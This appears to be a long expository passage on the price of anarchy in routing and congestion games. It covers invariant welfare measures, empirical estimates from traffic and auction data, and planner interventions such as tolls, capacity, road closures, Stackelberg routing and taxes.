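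Over this cycle, each road takes 2/3 of an hour on average, but the average journey takes 0.84 hours because most drivers are on the first road when it is slowest. A planner who compared only the roads' averages would wrongly think the traffic was in equilibrium. Regret is again positive, at about 0.17 hours a day.

These examples show that adaptive behaviour does not guarantee low regret. To apply the bound to a real system, we have to measure regret, or know that the learning method keeps it low at the speed at which people or software react.

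### Ratios that depend on the scale

Adding the same amount to every cost changes the price of anarchy but not what anybody does. Piliouras and colleagues show that averaging over starting points does not remove this dependence. In one of their two-player games, each player has a cost of 1 in the good equilibrium and 2 in the bad one. Under the replicator dynamic, 26 per cent of starting points lead to the bad equilibrium, so the average cost is 1.26 times the optimum. If we subtract 0.9 from every cost, learners follow the same paths, but the equilibrium costs become 0.1 and 1.1, and the average ratio rises to 3.64. In both cases, the average cost per player is 0.26 above the optimum.

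A similar problem arises when we add up different people's utilities. In standard expected-utility theory, we can change the unit and zero of a person's utility function without changing the preferences between gambles that it represents. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, point out that the sum of utilities depends on the units and zeros we choose, but the equilibria do not.

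In one prisoner's dilemma, two people each get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other person gets 1. The equilibrium total is 4 out of a possible 6, or 67 per cent. Measuring player 1's utility in units a third as large triples all of player 1's numbers. The equilibrium total becomes 6 + 2 = 8, and the highest total becomes 13, when player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates, so the equilibrium reaches only 62 per cent. A different outcome is now optimal, although nobody's preferences have changed.

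Shilov and colleagues therefore multiply people's gains instead of adding them. Each gain gᵢ is the amount by which person i's utility exceeds its level in a fallback outcome where nobody receives anything. In the example, with a fallback of 0, the product is 4 at the equilibrium and 9 if both cooperate. Tripling player 1's numbers gives 12 and 27, and the fraction is 4/9 both times. More generally, they use the weighted geometric mean

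G(s) = g₁(s)^w₁ · g₂(s)^w₂ · … · gₖ(s)^wₖ,

where the weights add up to 1. This is a form of Nash welfare, named after John Nash. Under standard conditions from social choice theory, it is the kind of measure that remains if we refuse to compare one person's utility with another's.

Ordinary smoothness adds up payoffs, so they replace it with a version for products. A game is (Λ, λ)-multiplicatively smooth if, for all outcomes s and s*,

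g₁(s*₁, s₋₁)^w₁ · … · gₖ(s*ₖ, s₋ₖ)^wₖ ≥ (1/Λ) · G(s*)^λ · G(s)^(1−λ),

with Λ at least 1 and λ above 0 and at most 1. Changing one person's unit multiplies both sides by the same factor, so the condition does not depend on units. At a pure equilibrium, nobody gains by switching alone, so G(s) is at least the left-hand side. Dividing by G(s)^(1−λ) then shows that G(s) is at least G(s*)/Λ^(1/λ).

Shilov and colleagues apply this to games in which each player chooses one resource and gets less from it as more players use it. Suppose fishing boats choose between lakes, and the boats on a lake share its catch equally. If one boat moves to the lake it would use in the optimum, it joins the boats already there. Averaged over all the boats, the number on that lake after the move is at most twice the number in the optimum. Doubling the number of boats halves the catch of each, so the equilibrium reaches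 at least half of the best possible G. If payoffs fall no faster than 1/xᵖ with x users, the guarantee is 1/2ᵖ. It also holds for coarse correlated equilibria, and so for players without regret.

The method's answer depends on the fallback, so it still requires choosing a zero. If the fallback in the prisoner's dilemma were −1 for both people, the gains would be 4 and 3 instead of 3 and 2, and the fraction would be 9/16 instead of 4/9. The method also requires everybody to gain something in every outcome other than the fallback. In an auction of one good, the losers gain nothing, so the product is always zero.

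The extension to learners covers only λ = 1 and applies G to each person's average gain, so somebody who gets 1 and 9 in alternate rounds counts the same as somebody who always gets 5. Shilov and colleagues work out bounds only for games with a single choice per player. They note that the same calculation gives a bound for pure equilibria when people choose between servers to minimise cost, but they leave cost games in general for future work.

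Multiplying gains also involves a judgement about fairness. If two people can gain either £100 and £1, or £11 each, the first outcome has the larger sum but the second has the larger product. When costs are already in money or minutes, adding them is a reasonable way to measure total loss, provided we are willing to count a pound or a minute equally for everyone.

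## How large are the losses in real systems?

To measure the price of anarchy of a road network, we need the total time drivers spend travelling and the total they would spend under the best possible routing. Sensors can roughly measure the first total, but researchers have to calculate the second from a model because drivers choose their own routes.

### From traffic data to a ratio

The calculation has four steps:

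1. Fit cost functions, which give the travel time on each road for any amount of traffic.
2. Infer demand, meaning how many people travel between each pair of places.
3. Compute the equilibrium and the optimum for that demand.
4. Divide the total travel time at the equilibrium by the total at the optimum.

Computing the two flows is routine, since each minimises a convex function. Inferring demand is the weakest step, because sensors count the cars on a road without recording where they came from or where they are going. Suppose a road runs from A through B to C, and a bypass runs straight from A to C. Sensors count 1,000 cars between A and B, 1,000 between B and C and none on the bypass. If the same 1,000 drivers are going from A to C, a planner might save time by moving some of them to the bypass. If 1,000 drivers are going from A to B and another 1,000 from B to C, the bypass is no use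 to any of them, so a planner could not save any time.

Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, carried out the whole calculation for highways in eastern Massachusetts. They took the average speed on more than 13,000 stretches of road for every minute of 2012 and converted it into traffic flow with a simple formula. They then looked for cost functions that made these flows as close as possible to an equilibrium. Their largest network has 258 road links and 1,122 pairs of origins and destinations, so there are far more unknown demands than observed flows.

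They tested the method on a benchmark network of Anaheim, California, for which the true answers are known. The fitted cost function came very close to the true one. To test the demand estimates, they added random errors of up to 20 per cent to the true figures and started the method from there. The method more than halved the mismatch with the observed flows but moved the demand figures only slightly closer to the truth.

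For evening traffic in April 2012, the average price of anarchy was about 1.5 on each of three overlapping networks. On the 74-link network, daily values ranged from close to 1 to above 2.2. They had no obvious correlation with the values for the 258-link network that contains it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the additional routes in the larger network, but errors in the inferred demand could also explain it.

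They also used the flows inferred from speeds as the equilibrium, so any mismatch between those flows and the estimated demand counts as a loss from selfish routing. On one Sunday they found almost no congestion, yet the calculated optimum still had less total travel time. Drivers who take the quickest route on uncongested roads are already at the optimum, so that difference probably comes from estimation errors. The average of 1.5 is therefore more likely too high than too low.

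### How the loss changes with the amount of traffic

The best-known early estimates for cities skipped the first two steps by assuming the cost functions and the demand. Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, modelled the main roads of Boston and Cambridge as 246 links. They used a BPR function with an exponent of 10 instead of the usual 4, and sent all the traffic from Harvard Square to Boston Common. The price of anarchy was 1 in very light traffic, rose and fell several times, and peaked at about 1.30 with 10,000 vehicles an hour. Similar calculations for a single journey in each city gave peaks of 1.24 in London and 1.28 in New York.

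A ratio of 1.30 means that perfect routing would save 23 per cent of the drivers' time. This figure is for a single journey with no other traffic on the roads, at the traffic volume that causes the greatest proportional loss, and the study observed no drivers. When Youn and colleagues closed each street in turn in the model, they found six links in Boston, seven in London and twelve in New York whose closure would shorten the average trip, as in Braess's paradox. These links might be different for another journey.

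With affine roads, where travel time is aₑxₑ + bₑ at traffic flow xₑ, the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is close to 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic. The equilibrium minimises the potential Φ = Σ(½aₑxₑ² + bₑxₑ), and the optimum minimises the total cost Σ(aₑxₑ² + bₑxₑ). In very light traffic the bₑ terms dominate, so the two sums are nearly equal. In very heavy traffic the aₑ terms dominate, so Φ is nearly half the total cost and almost the same flow minimises both. The two flows differ most in between, when congestion adds about as much time to a trip as the trip takes on empty roads.

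Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017) proved in *When is selfish routing bad?* that the price of anarchy tends to 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic in every network with polynomial travel times, provided that traffic on all journeys grows or shrinks in proportion. Their more general result requires travel times to vary regularly. For a travel-time function c, this means that c(tx)/c(t) approaches a positive, finite limit for every x > 0 as t grows (for heavy traffic) or shrinks to zero (for light traffic). One such function must also serve as a benchmark. Travel time on the best route must grow in proportion to it for the slowest journeys, and no faster than it for the others.

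If a road's travel time is a polynomial of degree p in its traffic x, it grows like xᵖ in heavy traffic. One more driver then adds about p + 1 times their own travel time to the total travel time. If this factor is the same on all the busy roads, the quickest route is also the one that adds least to the total. In very light traffic, the price of anarchy is exactly 1 if each journey has a single route that is quickest when empty, because everybody takes that route with or without a planner.

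The price of anarchy does not always approach 1 as traffic grows. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues describe three parallel roads with travel times of xᵈ, xᵈ(1 + ½ sin(log x)) and xᵈ(1 + ½ cos(log x)). The waves in these functions repeat at every scale, so the ratio keeps rising and falling and never comes close to 1. Real roads are unlikely to behave like this, but uneven growth in traffic is common and can also keep the ratio above 1. If traffic on Pigou's two roads stays at 1 and all the growth is on a separate road that takes no time to drive, however many people use it, total traffic grows without limit but the ratio stays at 4/3.

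Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues also calculated the price of anarchy for Sioux Falls, South Dakota, a standard test network with 528 origin-destination pairs and BPR functions mostly of degree 4. The ratio is exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour. By the median volume, about 360,000 trips, it has peaked and fallen to about 1.005. They conclude that in heavy traffic, tolls or rerouting would gain little over leaving drivers alone.

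The gain from central control is small compared with total travel time, but it can grow even as the price of anarchy falls. On two parallel roads with travel times x and x², where x is the traffic on each road, 100 units of traffic give a price of anarchy of 1.008 and a total loss of 73. With 400 units, the price of anarchy falls to 1.004 but the loss rises to 646. Central control with a fixed cost may therefore be easier to justify when traffic is heavy.

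Between the extremes, Wang and colleagues found that the price of anarchy on affine roads peaks only where the set of quickest routes changes. This pattern also holds when traffic on different journeys varies separately. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2019) had proved the single-journey case in *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*. They also showed that the set changes at only finitely many volumes, although the number of such volumes can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

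Public transport may follow a different curve. *An Exact System Optimum Assignment Model for Transit Demand Management* (2025) reports that an index of possible improvement rises from 0.36 at present demand to 0.53 when demand is 65 per cent higher. Demand may still be below the level at which the price of anarchy peaks, or the network may not meet the conditions for the ratio to return to 1.

### What recorded trips show

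*Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) measured individual trips instead of estimating demand. Nearly 16,000 students in Singapore carried sensors that logged their position every 13 seconds for up to four days. The study compared the duration of their morning trips to school with the time Google's route planner gives for the same trips in free-flowing traffic. The ratio of the two is an upper bound on the price of anarchy for these trips, because no routing plan can make them faster than they would be on empty roads. It was 1.34 overall, 1.18 for public transport and 1.86 for cars.

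The bound for cars is loose. A typical car trip took about 22 minutes and would have taken about 12 on empty roads. Some of the extra ten minutes comes from poor routing, but the rest comes from the number of cars, which no choice of routes can change. The overall figure also seems to depend on how the team processed the data, since an earlier version of the paper, *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017), put it between 1.11 and 1.22.

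The sensors also give a rough measure of regret. Monnot and colleagues grouped students who lived within about 400 metres of each other and left for the same school at about the same time by the same type of transport. Trips averaged 29 minutes, and students who were not the fastest in their group took on average six minutes longer than the fastest. This test is stricter than regret in the theory because it compares a trip with the best one that day, not with the best fixed route over many days. Part of the gap is probably luck, since only 113 of the 230 groups that appeared on more than one day had the same fastest student each time.

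Students who used the same type of transport on different days also took the same route in about 94 per cent of cases. This is some evidence against the daily swings between roads that fast learners can produce, although the data cover only four days.

*Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (Benita, Bilò and colleagues, 2020) later found that nearly 80 per cent of commuters in Singapore data chose routes that, on empty roads, would take less than twice as long as the quickest one. In Pigou's example that ratio is infinite, because the narrow road takes no time when empty. If all drivers consider only routes within that factor of two, the worst-case price of anarchy falls from 2.151 to 1.699 for degree 4, and from 4/3 to 1.207 for affine roads.

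The ceiling also depends on the shape of the network. For degree 4, it is only 1.365 if the available routes meet only at their ends. These figures assume that the planner may use only the same routes as the drivers, which does not hold for a fifth of commuters. Even so, the theoretical ceiling of 1.699 is lower than the measured bound of 1.86 for car trips, so it may be the tighter limit on the loss here.

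### Guarantees from observed bids

Researchers can see the bids in an auction but not what the goods are worth to the bidders. Hoy, Nekipelov and Syrgkanis, in *Efficiency Guarantees from Data* (2015), bound the loss by the worst case that fits the observed behaviour, rather than the worst case over all possible auctions.

Suppose that in a first-price auction, the bidder who values the good most has a value of 100, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 30 to 50. She could bid 50 and win every time, so her profit at equilibrium is at least 50. The seller collects at least 40 on average, because the winning bid is never below the highest rival bid. Welfare is therefore at least 90 out of 100.

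The guarantee is lowest if her value is about 64. She could then bid 47 and win 85 per cent of the time, for an expected profit of 14.45. Adding the seller's 40 gives 54.45, or 85 per cent of 64. So we can guarantee 85 per cent of the optimum without knowing her value, compared with 63 per cent for first-price auctions in general. If the highest rival bid were always 40, she could win by bidding slightly more, and nothing would be lost.

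Hoy and colleagues applied their method to a week of advertising auctions on Bing for each of eleven search phrases. These auctions rank advertisements by the bid and a quality score. Bing's scores differ from the advertisements' actual quality, and theory alone gives no guarantee in that case. Using the auction data, they could guarantee about 80 per cent of the optimum on average. The true figure may be higher, but eleven phrases are a small sample.

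Hartline reports plenty of evidence that regular advertisers' bids are not an equilibrium of the individual auction, and describes a 2015 method that infers their values by assuming only that they have low regret. The example above also needs only that assumption, because it compares the bidder's profit with what one fixed bid would earn.

### Measured losses and theoretical ceilings

| Study | System | Price of anarchy | Worst case for the same type of system |
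|---|---|---|---|
| Youn and colleagues | Boston, one journey at the worst volume | 1.30 | 3.51 |
| Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues | Sioux Falls at median volume | 1.005 | 2.151 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Eastern Massachusetts highways, evenings | about 1.5 | depends on the fitted curve |
| Monnot and colleagues | Singapore, car trips to school | at most 1.86 | 2.151 |
| *Efficiency Guarantees from Data* | Bing advertising auctions | at least 80% of optimal welfare | no guarantee |

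The first two rows are simulations, and the last two are bounds. Only the Massachusetts figure is an estimate from observed traffic, and it depends on the least reliable step. In Boston, selfish routing added 30% to the optimal total travel time, about an eighth of the 251% it could add in the worst network whose travel times rise as steeply with traffic. The worst case requires both a road that takes no time to travel when empty and a particular amount of traffic, and real networks seldom come close to meeting both conditions.

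### What the estimates leave out

The road studies take the number of trips as given. If better routing made driving quicker, some people who now stay at home or take the train would drive, and part of the time saved would be lost. But those trips would be worth something to the people who make them. Total travel time includes the time the trips take but not their benefits, so it would be lowest if nobody travelled.

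The studies also leave out changes in when people travel. *Collective Departure Time Allocation in Large-scale Urban Networks* (2024) models drivers who choose a departure time based on when they want to arrive. The optimum in this model minimises a total cost that differs from total travel time. It has less total travel time than the equilibrium, but it spreads costs most unequally among drivers.

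People also care about more than travel time. A car user was fastest in nearly 80 per cent of about 1,400 groups of Singapore students that included both car and public transport users. On average, public transport users took about eight and a half minutes longer than the fastest car user. They chose badly if only time counts, but they may have saved money, and they kept cars off the road.

*Informal and Privatized Transit* (2026) defines two prices of anarchy for a minibus network run by independent drivers, one for the drivers' total profit and one for the number of passengers carried. The same equilibrium can be close to optimal on one measure and far from it on the other.

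Observed traffic is also already partly controlled. The San Francisco Bay Area charges a uniform $7 toll on five bridges, but traffic there is still inefficient according to the calibrated model in *Congestion Pricing for Efficiency and Equity* (2024). A ratio measured in such a place reflects the loss that remains under existing tolls, which could be larger or smaller than the loss without them. In a model of Zurich with 14,178 trips, *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) finds that the ratio first rises with the toll and then falls. The ratio peaks at a toll nearly 40 per cent higher under one assumption about how to compare groups of travellers than under another.

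## What can be achieved short of full central control?

A planner who cannot dictate everyone's strategy may still be able to recommend strategies, add capacity, close a road, charge a toll or direct part of the traffic. Each measure requires more power than the one before, and each has a provable guarantee in some class of games.

### Proposing an outcome

The price of stability measures the best that a suggestion can achieve, and in the earlier cost-sharing games it can be far below the price of anarchy. In the general version of those games, each of k players must connect certain points in a network, and the players who use a link split its cost equally. An equilibrium can cost k times the optimum but no more, because each player could instead pay alone for the part of the optimal network they need, which costs at most as much as the whole network.

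In *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues proved the limit mentioned earlier, that with k players the best equilibrium costs at most H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times the optimum. The proof uses a potential Φ, to which a link with cost c and x users contributes c(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/x). Φ is at least the total cost of the links in use and at most H(k) times that cost. If the players start at a suggested optimum and take turns switching to routes that cost them less, each switch lowers Φ. The equilibrium they reach therefore costs at most the initial Φ, which is at most H(k) times the cost of the optimum.

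The earlier example in which players leave a shared link one by one shows how Φ limits the damage. With three players, the shared link costs 1.01 and the private links cost 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

| | Total cost | Potential Φ |
|---|---|---|
| All three share | 1.010 | 1.852 |
| Player 3 leaves | 1.343 | 1.848 |
| Player 2 leaves | 1.843 | 1.843 |
| Player 1 leaves | 1.833 | 1.833 |

Each player saves 0.01 or less by leaving, but the first two departures raise the total cost by 0.33 and 0.50. The total cost can never exceed the initial potential Φ of 1.852, which is H(3) = 11/6 times the cost of sharing.

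The same argument works from any starting point. If the planner can find only a network that costs 20 per cent more than the optimum, suggesting it leads to an equilibrium that costs at most 1.2 · H(k) times the optimum. This is useful because even deciding whether a game has an equilibrium below a given cost is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for such a problem would also solve thousands of others for which nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists (the conjecture that P ≠ NP).

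The price of stability reaches H(k) only when some links are one-way. When links work in both directions, a player who leaves the shared route can often rejoin it cheaply, and the price of stability is lower. Suppose towns A and B each want a connection to a power station. A direct line costs 2 for either town, and a line between the towns costs 1.01. The optimum is one direct line plus the line between the towns, for 3.01. But the town at the far end would pay 1.01 plus half of the direct line, or 2.01, so it builds its own direct line for 2. The total is then 4, just under 4/3 of the optimum. Anshelevich and colleagues proved that the price of stability never exceeds 4/3 for two players with one endpoint in common. *Improved Bounds on the Price of Stability in Network Cost Sharing*, by Lee and Ligett, covers larger two-way networks in which every junction has a player who needs a connection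 to the same point. It proves that the price of stability in these networks grows at most in proportion to log log log k. When they wrote, the highest value known from examples of this kind was 1.818.

How the players split the costs also matters. If they pay in proportion to their traffic instead of equally, even the best equilibrium can cost a multiple of the optimum that grows in proportion to k.

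The potential also limits the price of stability in congestion games, where sharing a resource makes it slower. If delays are polynomials of degree d with nonnegative coefficients, total delay in the best equilibrium is at most d + 1 times the optimum. For affine delays this bound is 2, compared with 5/2 for the worst equilibrium. If all players start from the same point, the bound for the best equilibrium falls to 4/3, the same as for a continuum of drivers.

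### Adding capacity

No bound on the price of anarchy holds for all cost functions, but extra capacity can make up for selfish routing no matter how steeply travel times rise with traffic. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that traffic at equilibrium never takes more total time than twice as much traffic routed optimally on the same network.

The proof can be written much like the one for affine roads. Let x be the equilibrium flow, and let y be any flow that carries twice the traffic between each pair of places. Freeze the travel times at their equilibrium values. Every driver in x is on a quickest route at those times, so twice as many drivers need at least twice the total time:

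2 · C(x) ≤ Σ cₑ(xₑ) · yₑ.

On each road,

cₑ(xₑ) · yₑ ≤ cₑ(yₑ) · yₑ + cₑ(xₑ) · xₑ.

If yₑ is at least xₑ, the first term on the right is large enough, because travel times never fall as traffic rises. If yₑ is smaller than xₑ, the second term is large enough. Summing over the roads gives 2 · C(x) ≤ C(y) + C(x), so C(x) ≤ C(y). With 1 + γ times the traffic instead of twice, the same steps give C(x) ≤ C(y)/γ.

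The theorem about extra traffic also implies a result about extra capacity. Suppose an upgrade changes each road's travel time from c(x) to c(x/2)/2. An equilibrium on the upgraded network then has the same total time as an equilibrium with half the traffic on the old one. By the theorem, that is at most the optimal time for the full traffic on the old network, so the upgrade reduces total time at least as much as perfect control would. For a data link with delay 1/(u − x), the new delay is 1/(2u − x), so the upgrade exactly doubles the capacity. Roads are harder to upgrade in this way, because extra lanes do not halve the travel time on an empty road.

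Less than double the capacity is often enough. Roughgarden (2016), in *Over-Provisioning and Atomic Selfish Routing*, uses the price of anarchy to justify the common practice of running communication networks with spare capacity. The earlier bound for links with delay 1/(u − x), known as M/M/1 queues, can be written in terms of spare capacity. If at least a fraction β of each link's capacity is unused at equilibrium, the price of anarchy is at most

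½(1 + 1/√β).

With 10 per cent spare, this is ½(1 + √10), or about 2.08. With 50 per cent it is 1.21.

Two links are enough to reach the bound. One has capacity 1 and a delay of 1/(1 − x) when it carries traffic x, and the other is a long detour with a constant delay of 10. If the traffic is 0.9, all of it takes the first link, so the delay is 1/0.1 = 10 and the total delay is 9. A planner would put only 0.684 on the first link, reducing its delay to 3.16, and send the remaining 0.216 on the detour. Each link then contributes 2.16, for a total of 4.32. The total without a planner is 9/4.32 ≈ 2.08 times as high.

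When each player counts, the corresponding comparison is with an optimum in which every player has a twin. In affine congestion games, neither of the two copies' strategies in that optimum would be an improvement for a player at equilibrium. Adding up these conditions over both copies of all players, and using the inequality behind the 5/2 bound, gives

2 · C(s) ≤ (5/3) · C(s*) + (1/3) · C(s),

so C(s) ≤ C(s*). In the three-player game with small and large bundles, the bad equilibrium costs 15. With six players, the optimum puts two people on each of the six resources and costs 24. The affine costs are essential here. If costs can rise arbitrarily steeply and each player must use a single route, no result of this kind holds.

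In games about benefits, the extra players join the equilibrium instead. If ℓ copies of each firm compete in a valid utility game, welfare at equilibrium is at least ℓ/(ℓ + 1) of the original optimum, or 2/3 with two copies. No number of copies guarantees the full optimum. In the earlier example of a city and small towns, let the city be worth 20 and let there be two copies of each of the ten firms. All 20 firms can choose the city, where each earns 1 and gains nothing by leaving. Welfare is then 20, while the original ten firms could have reached 29.

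### Closing roads and slowing them down

Closing the roads that cause Braess's paradox costs almost nothing and can shorten everyone's journey. With affine travel times, this cuts travel time by a factor of at most 4/3, but with arbitrary travel times the factor can be as large as half the number of junctions. In a network of eight junctions, for example, closing three roads can cut everyone's journey from four hours to one.

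Finding the right roads to close is NP-hard, and Roughgarden showed that even an approximate answer is hard to find. An example starts with a network of one-way roads that take no time to travel, with four marked junctions s₁, s₂, t₁ and t₂. We add a start s and a destination t. The roads from s to s₁ and from t₂ to t are narrow and take x hours when a fraction x of the traffic uses them. The roads from s to s₂ and from t₁ to t always take one hour.

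If some route from s₁ to t₁ never meets some route from s₂ to t₂, we can close everything else. Half of the traffic then takes each route, and the journey takes 3/2 hours. If every such pair of routes meets, drivers can switch routes where they meet and use both narrow roads. They all do so, and the journey takes 2 hours. It also takes 2 hours if we close enough roads to leave only one of the two routes.

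Deciding whether two routes that never meet exist is NP-hard. So, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm for choosing road closures can guarantee a travel time within a factor smaller than 4/3 of the best possible. Closing nothing already guarantees 4/3 when each road's travel time is an affine function of its traffic, so no fast algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee than leaving the network alone. A planner may still spot a harmful road in a particular city.

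A planner can make a road slower when it is busy instead of closing it. *Coordination mechanisms* are rules of this kind that the planner fixes in advance, without knowing how much traffic there will be. On Pigou's roads, the planner lets the narrow road take up to half a unit of traffic and makes it impassable beyond that, so the drivers' choices match the optimum at every level of traffic. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* extends the idea to any set of parallel roads with affine travel times and brings the price of anarchy below 4/3, even with the added delays included in the cost.

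On two roads, a fixed limit on traffic lowers the price of anarchy to 5/4. The limit is too strict when traffic is heavy, because the planner would want more cars on both roads. Adding a finite delay over a range of traffic levels lowers the price of anarchy to about 1.192, and no rule of this kind can get it below 1.191.

Added delay can shorten journeys only if it jumps at some level of traffic. Suppose instead that it rises smoothly, and that every journey took L hours at the old equilibrium. If traffic has moved at the new equilibrium, some road carries more than before and takes at least L hours. With smooth delays, all roads in use at equilibrium take equally long, so nobody's journey is shorter than before.

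The paper suggests practical measures such as limiting how many cars may enter a road or lowering its speed limit when traffic passes a threshold. The entry limit works only if it turns drivers away. If they queue until the narrow road, including the wait, takes as long as the highway, everybody again spends an hour travelling.

### Tolls

A toll changes drivers' choices without slowing anybody down. The marginal-cost toll on a road is the delay that one more driver causes to the others, x · c′(x), at the optimal flow. On Pigou's roads, half the drivers take the narrow road at the optimum, and c′(x) = 1 on that road, so its toll is worth half an hour. The highway's travel time does not depend on traffic, so its toll is zero. With a fraction x of the drivers on the narrow road, travel time plus toll is x + 1/2 hours there and 1 hour on the highway. These are equal at x = 1/2, the optimum.

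However, drivers on the narrow road now travel for 30 minutes and pay a toll worth another 30, while the others still travel for an hour, so nobody is better or worse off than before. The whole gain is the toll revenue, which is worth 15 minutes per driver, averaged over both roads. If the planner returns it equally to all drivers, each is better off by that amount.

Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005), in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, studied tolls whose revenue isn't returned to drivers, so that tolls count as a loss. They proved that marginal-cost tolls never reduce the sum of travel time and tolls when all drivers share one start and destination and each road has an affine travel time, aₑx + bₑ at traffic x. With its toll, a road costs 2aₑyₑ + bₑ at the optimal flow y, so drivers behave as if each road took 2aₑx + bₑ. Half the original traffic on such roads would have the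 same journey cost as all of it on the original roads, since 2aₑ(xₑ/2) + bₑ = aₑxₑ + bₑ. Going from half the traffic to all of it cannot lower the journey cost, so each driver's cost with tolls is at least what it was without them.

Tolls other than marginal-cost tolls can help even if the money is lost. In Braess's network, marginal-cost tolls charge the equivalent of half an hour on each narrow road. Each driver travels for 3/2 hours and pays half an hour's worth of tolls, for a total of 2 hours, the same as without tolls. A toll worth half an hour on the new road alone makes everybody avoid that road, so journeys fall to 3/2 hours and nobody pays anything.

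This toll works by closing a road. Cole and colleagues proved that with affine travel times, tolls cannot do better than closing the right roads if toll payments count as a loss. Finding the best tolls is therefore as hard as finding the best closures, and no fast algorithm can guarantee a cost below 4/3 of the minimum. When travel times rise steeply with traffic, tolls can outperform closures by a factor of up to half the number of junctions.

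To set marginal-cost tolls, the planner also has to know how much drivers value their time. Suppose the toll on Pigou's narrow road is £5, which is right if everyone values an hour at £10. If they value it at £20, the toll is equivalent to only a quarter of an hour, so three quarters of them take the narrow road and the average journey is about 49 minutes instead of 45. When drivers value time differently from one another, marginal-cost tolls in some networks make total travel time longer than it would be with no tolls.

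### Directing part of the traffic

A planner may control some drivers even if it does not control most of them. For example, a network operator could sell cheaper access to customers who let it choose their routes. In *Stackelberg routing*, the planner routes a share α of the traffic first, and everybody else then takes the quickest route available. The name comes from a type of game in which a leader moves before the others.

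If the planner controls half the drivers in Pigou's example, it can send them all down the highway. The others take the narrow road, and the result is the optimum. Splitting the controlled drivers in the optimal proportions is less effective. Suppose the highway takes 1 hour and the narrow road takes 3x/2 hours, where x is the fraction of drivers on it. The optimum puts 2/3 of the drivers on the highway, for an average of 5/6 of an hour. A planner who controls half the drivers and splits them in the same proportions puts 1/3 of all drivers on the highway and 1/6 on the narrow road. The selfish half then fill the narrow road until it also takes an hour, so the planner gains nothing. Sending all the controlled drivers down the highway brings the average down to 7/8 of an hour.

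Roughgarden generalised this to a rule for any number of parallel roads. The controller works out the optimal assignment of traffic, then sends the controlled traffic to the road that is slowest under that assignment until it carries its optimal amount, then to the next slowest, and so on. Total travel time is then at most 1/α times the optimum for any cost functions, and at most 4/(3 + α) times for affine ones.

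| Share controlled | Any cost functions | Affine cost functions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | no bound | 1.333 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.290 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.231 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.143 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The main case in the proof of the 1/α bound is when selfish drivers use every road. All roads then take the same time L, so the total travel time for one unit of traffic is L. Selfish drivers use even the road that is slowest in the optimum, so the controlled traffic did not fill that road to its optimal level, and the optimum puts more than α units of traffic there. That road takes at least L in the optimum. Otherwise every road would take less than L and carry less traffic than it does now, which is impossible because the total traffic is the same. The total travel time in the optimum is therefore at least α · L. If selfish drivers avoid some roads, induction on the number of roads completes the proof.

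No strategy can guarantee a better result. Suppose the highway takes 1 hour and the narrow road takes 2x hours, where x is the fraction of all drivers who use it, and the planner controls half of the drivers. Without control, half of the drivers take each road and every journey takes an hour. The most the planner can do is send its half down the highway, but the other half still takes the narrow road, so every journey still takes an hour. The optimum puts a quarter of the drivers on the narrow road, for an average of 7/8 of an hour, so the ratio of the planner's average to the optimum is 8/7, or 4/(3 + 1/2). If the narrow road instead takes (2x)ᵖ hours, the planner's average is still 1 hour, while the optimum approaches 1/2 as p grows, so the ratio approaches 2.

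These guarantees depend on the roads being parallel. The 1/α bound fails even in Braess's network, which has only four junctions. The rule is quick to compute, but finding the best strategy for a given set of parallel roads is NP-hard, even with affine travel times.

### When the planner's own problem is too hard

So far the benchmark has been the true optimum. A planner can usually compute it for a continuum of drivers, but not when each player counts. Paccagnan and Gairing (2021), in *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*, worked out exactly how close a fast algorithm can come, even with complete control over every player. If all resources have the same cost function c, then unless P = NP no algorithm that runs in polynomial time can guarantee a total below ρ times the optimum, where

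ρ = the largest value, over whole numbers x ≥ 1, of E[P · c(P)] / (x · c(x)).

Here P is a random number of users that follows a Poisson distribution with mean x, which arises when many people choose independently among many resources. The numerator is the average cost of a resource when users are scattered at random, and the denominator is its cost when the players coordinate so that it has exactly x users. In the games that Paccagnan and Gairing construct, deciding whether the players can coordinate is itself NP-hard.

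For c(x) = x, the numerator is E[P²]. A Poisson variable's variance equals its mean, so E[P²] = x² + x. Dividing by x² gives 1 + 1/x, which reaches its largest value, 2, at x = 1. So no fast planner can guarantee a cost below twice the optimum in affine congestion games, while the cost with unregulated players is already at most 5/2 times the optimum.

Paccagnan and Gairing also show how to compute taxes that bring the worst case down to ρ, or as close to it as we like. They drop the requirement that each player choose a single bundle and replace the cost x · c(x) of each resource with its Poisson average. The resulting problem is convex and can be solved quickly. Its solution sets a tax on each resource that depends on how many people use it. A smoothness-style argument proves the bound for all coarse correlated equilibria, and so for no-regret players. With affine costs, taxes therefore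 guarantee a ratio of 2, the same as the best fast algorithm with full control. No other measure that a planner can compute quickly, such as a suggestion or a rule for slowing down resources, can guarantee a lower ratio.

For costs of degree d, ρ is the number of ways to sort d + 1 objects into groups, known as a Bell number. When d = 2, for example, three objects can be grouped in five ways, so ρ is 5.

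| Degree of cost function | Worst equilibrium without taxes | Best fast planner, or taxes | Upper bound for the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 41.5 | 15 | 4 |
| 4 | about 268 | 52 | 5 |

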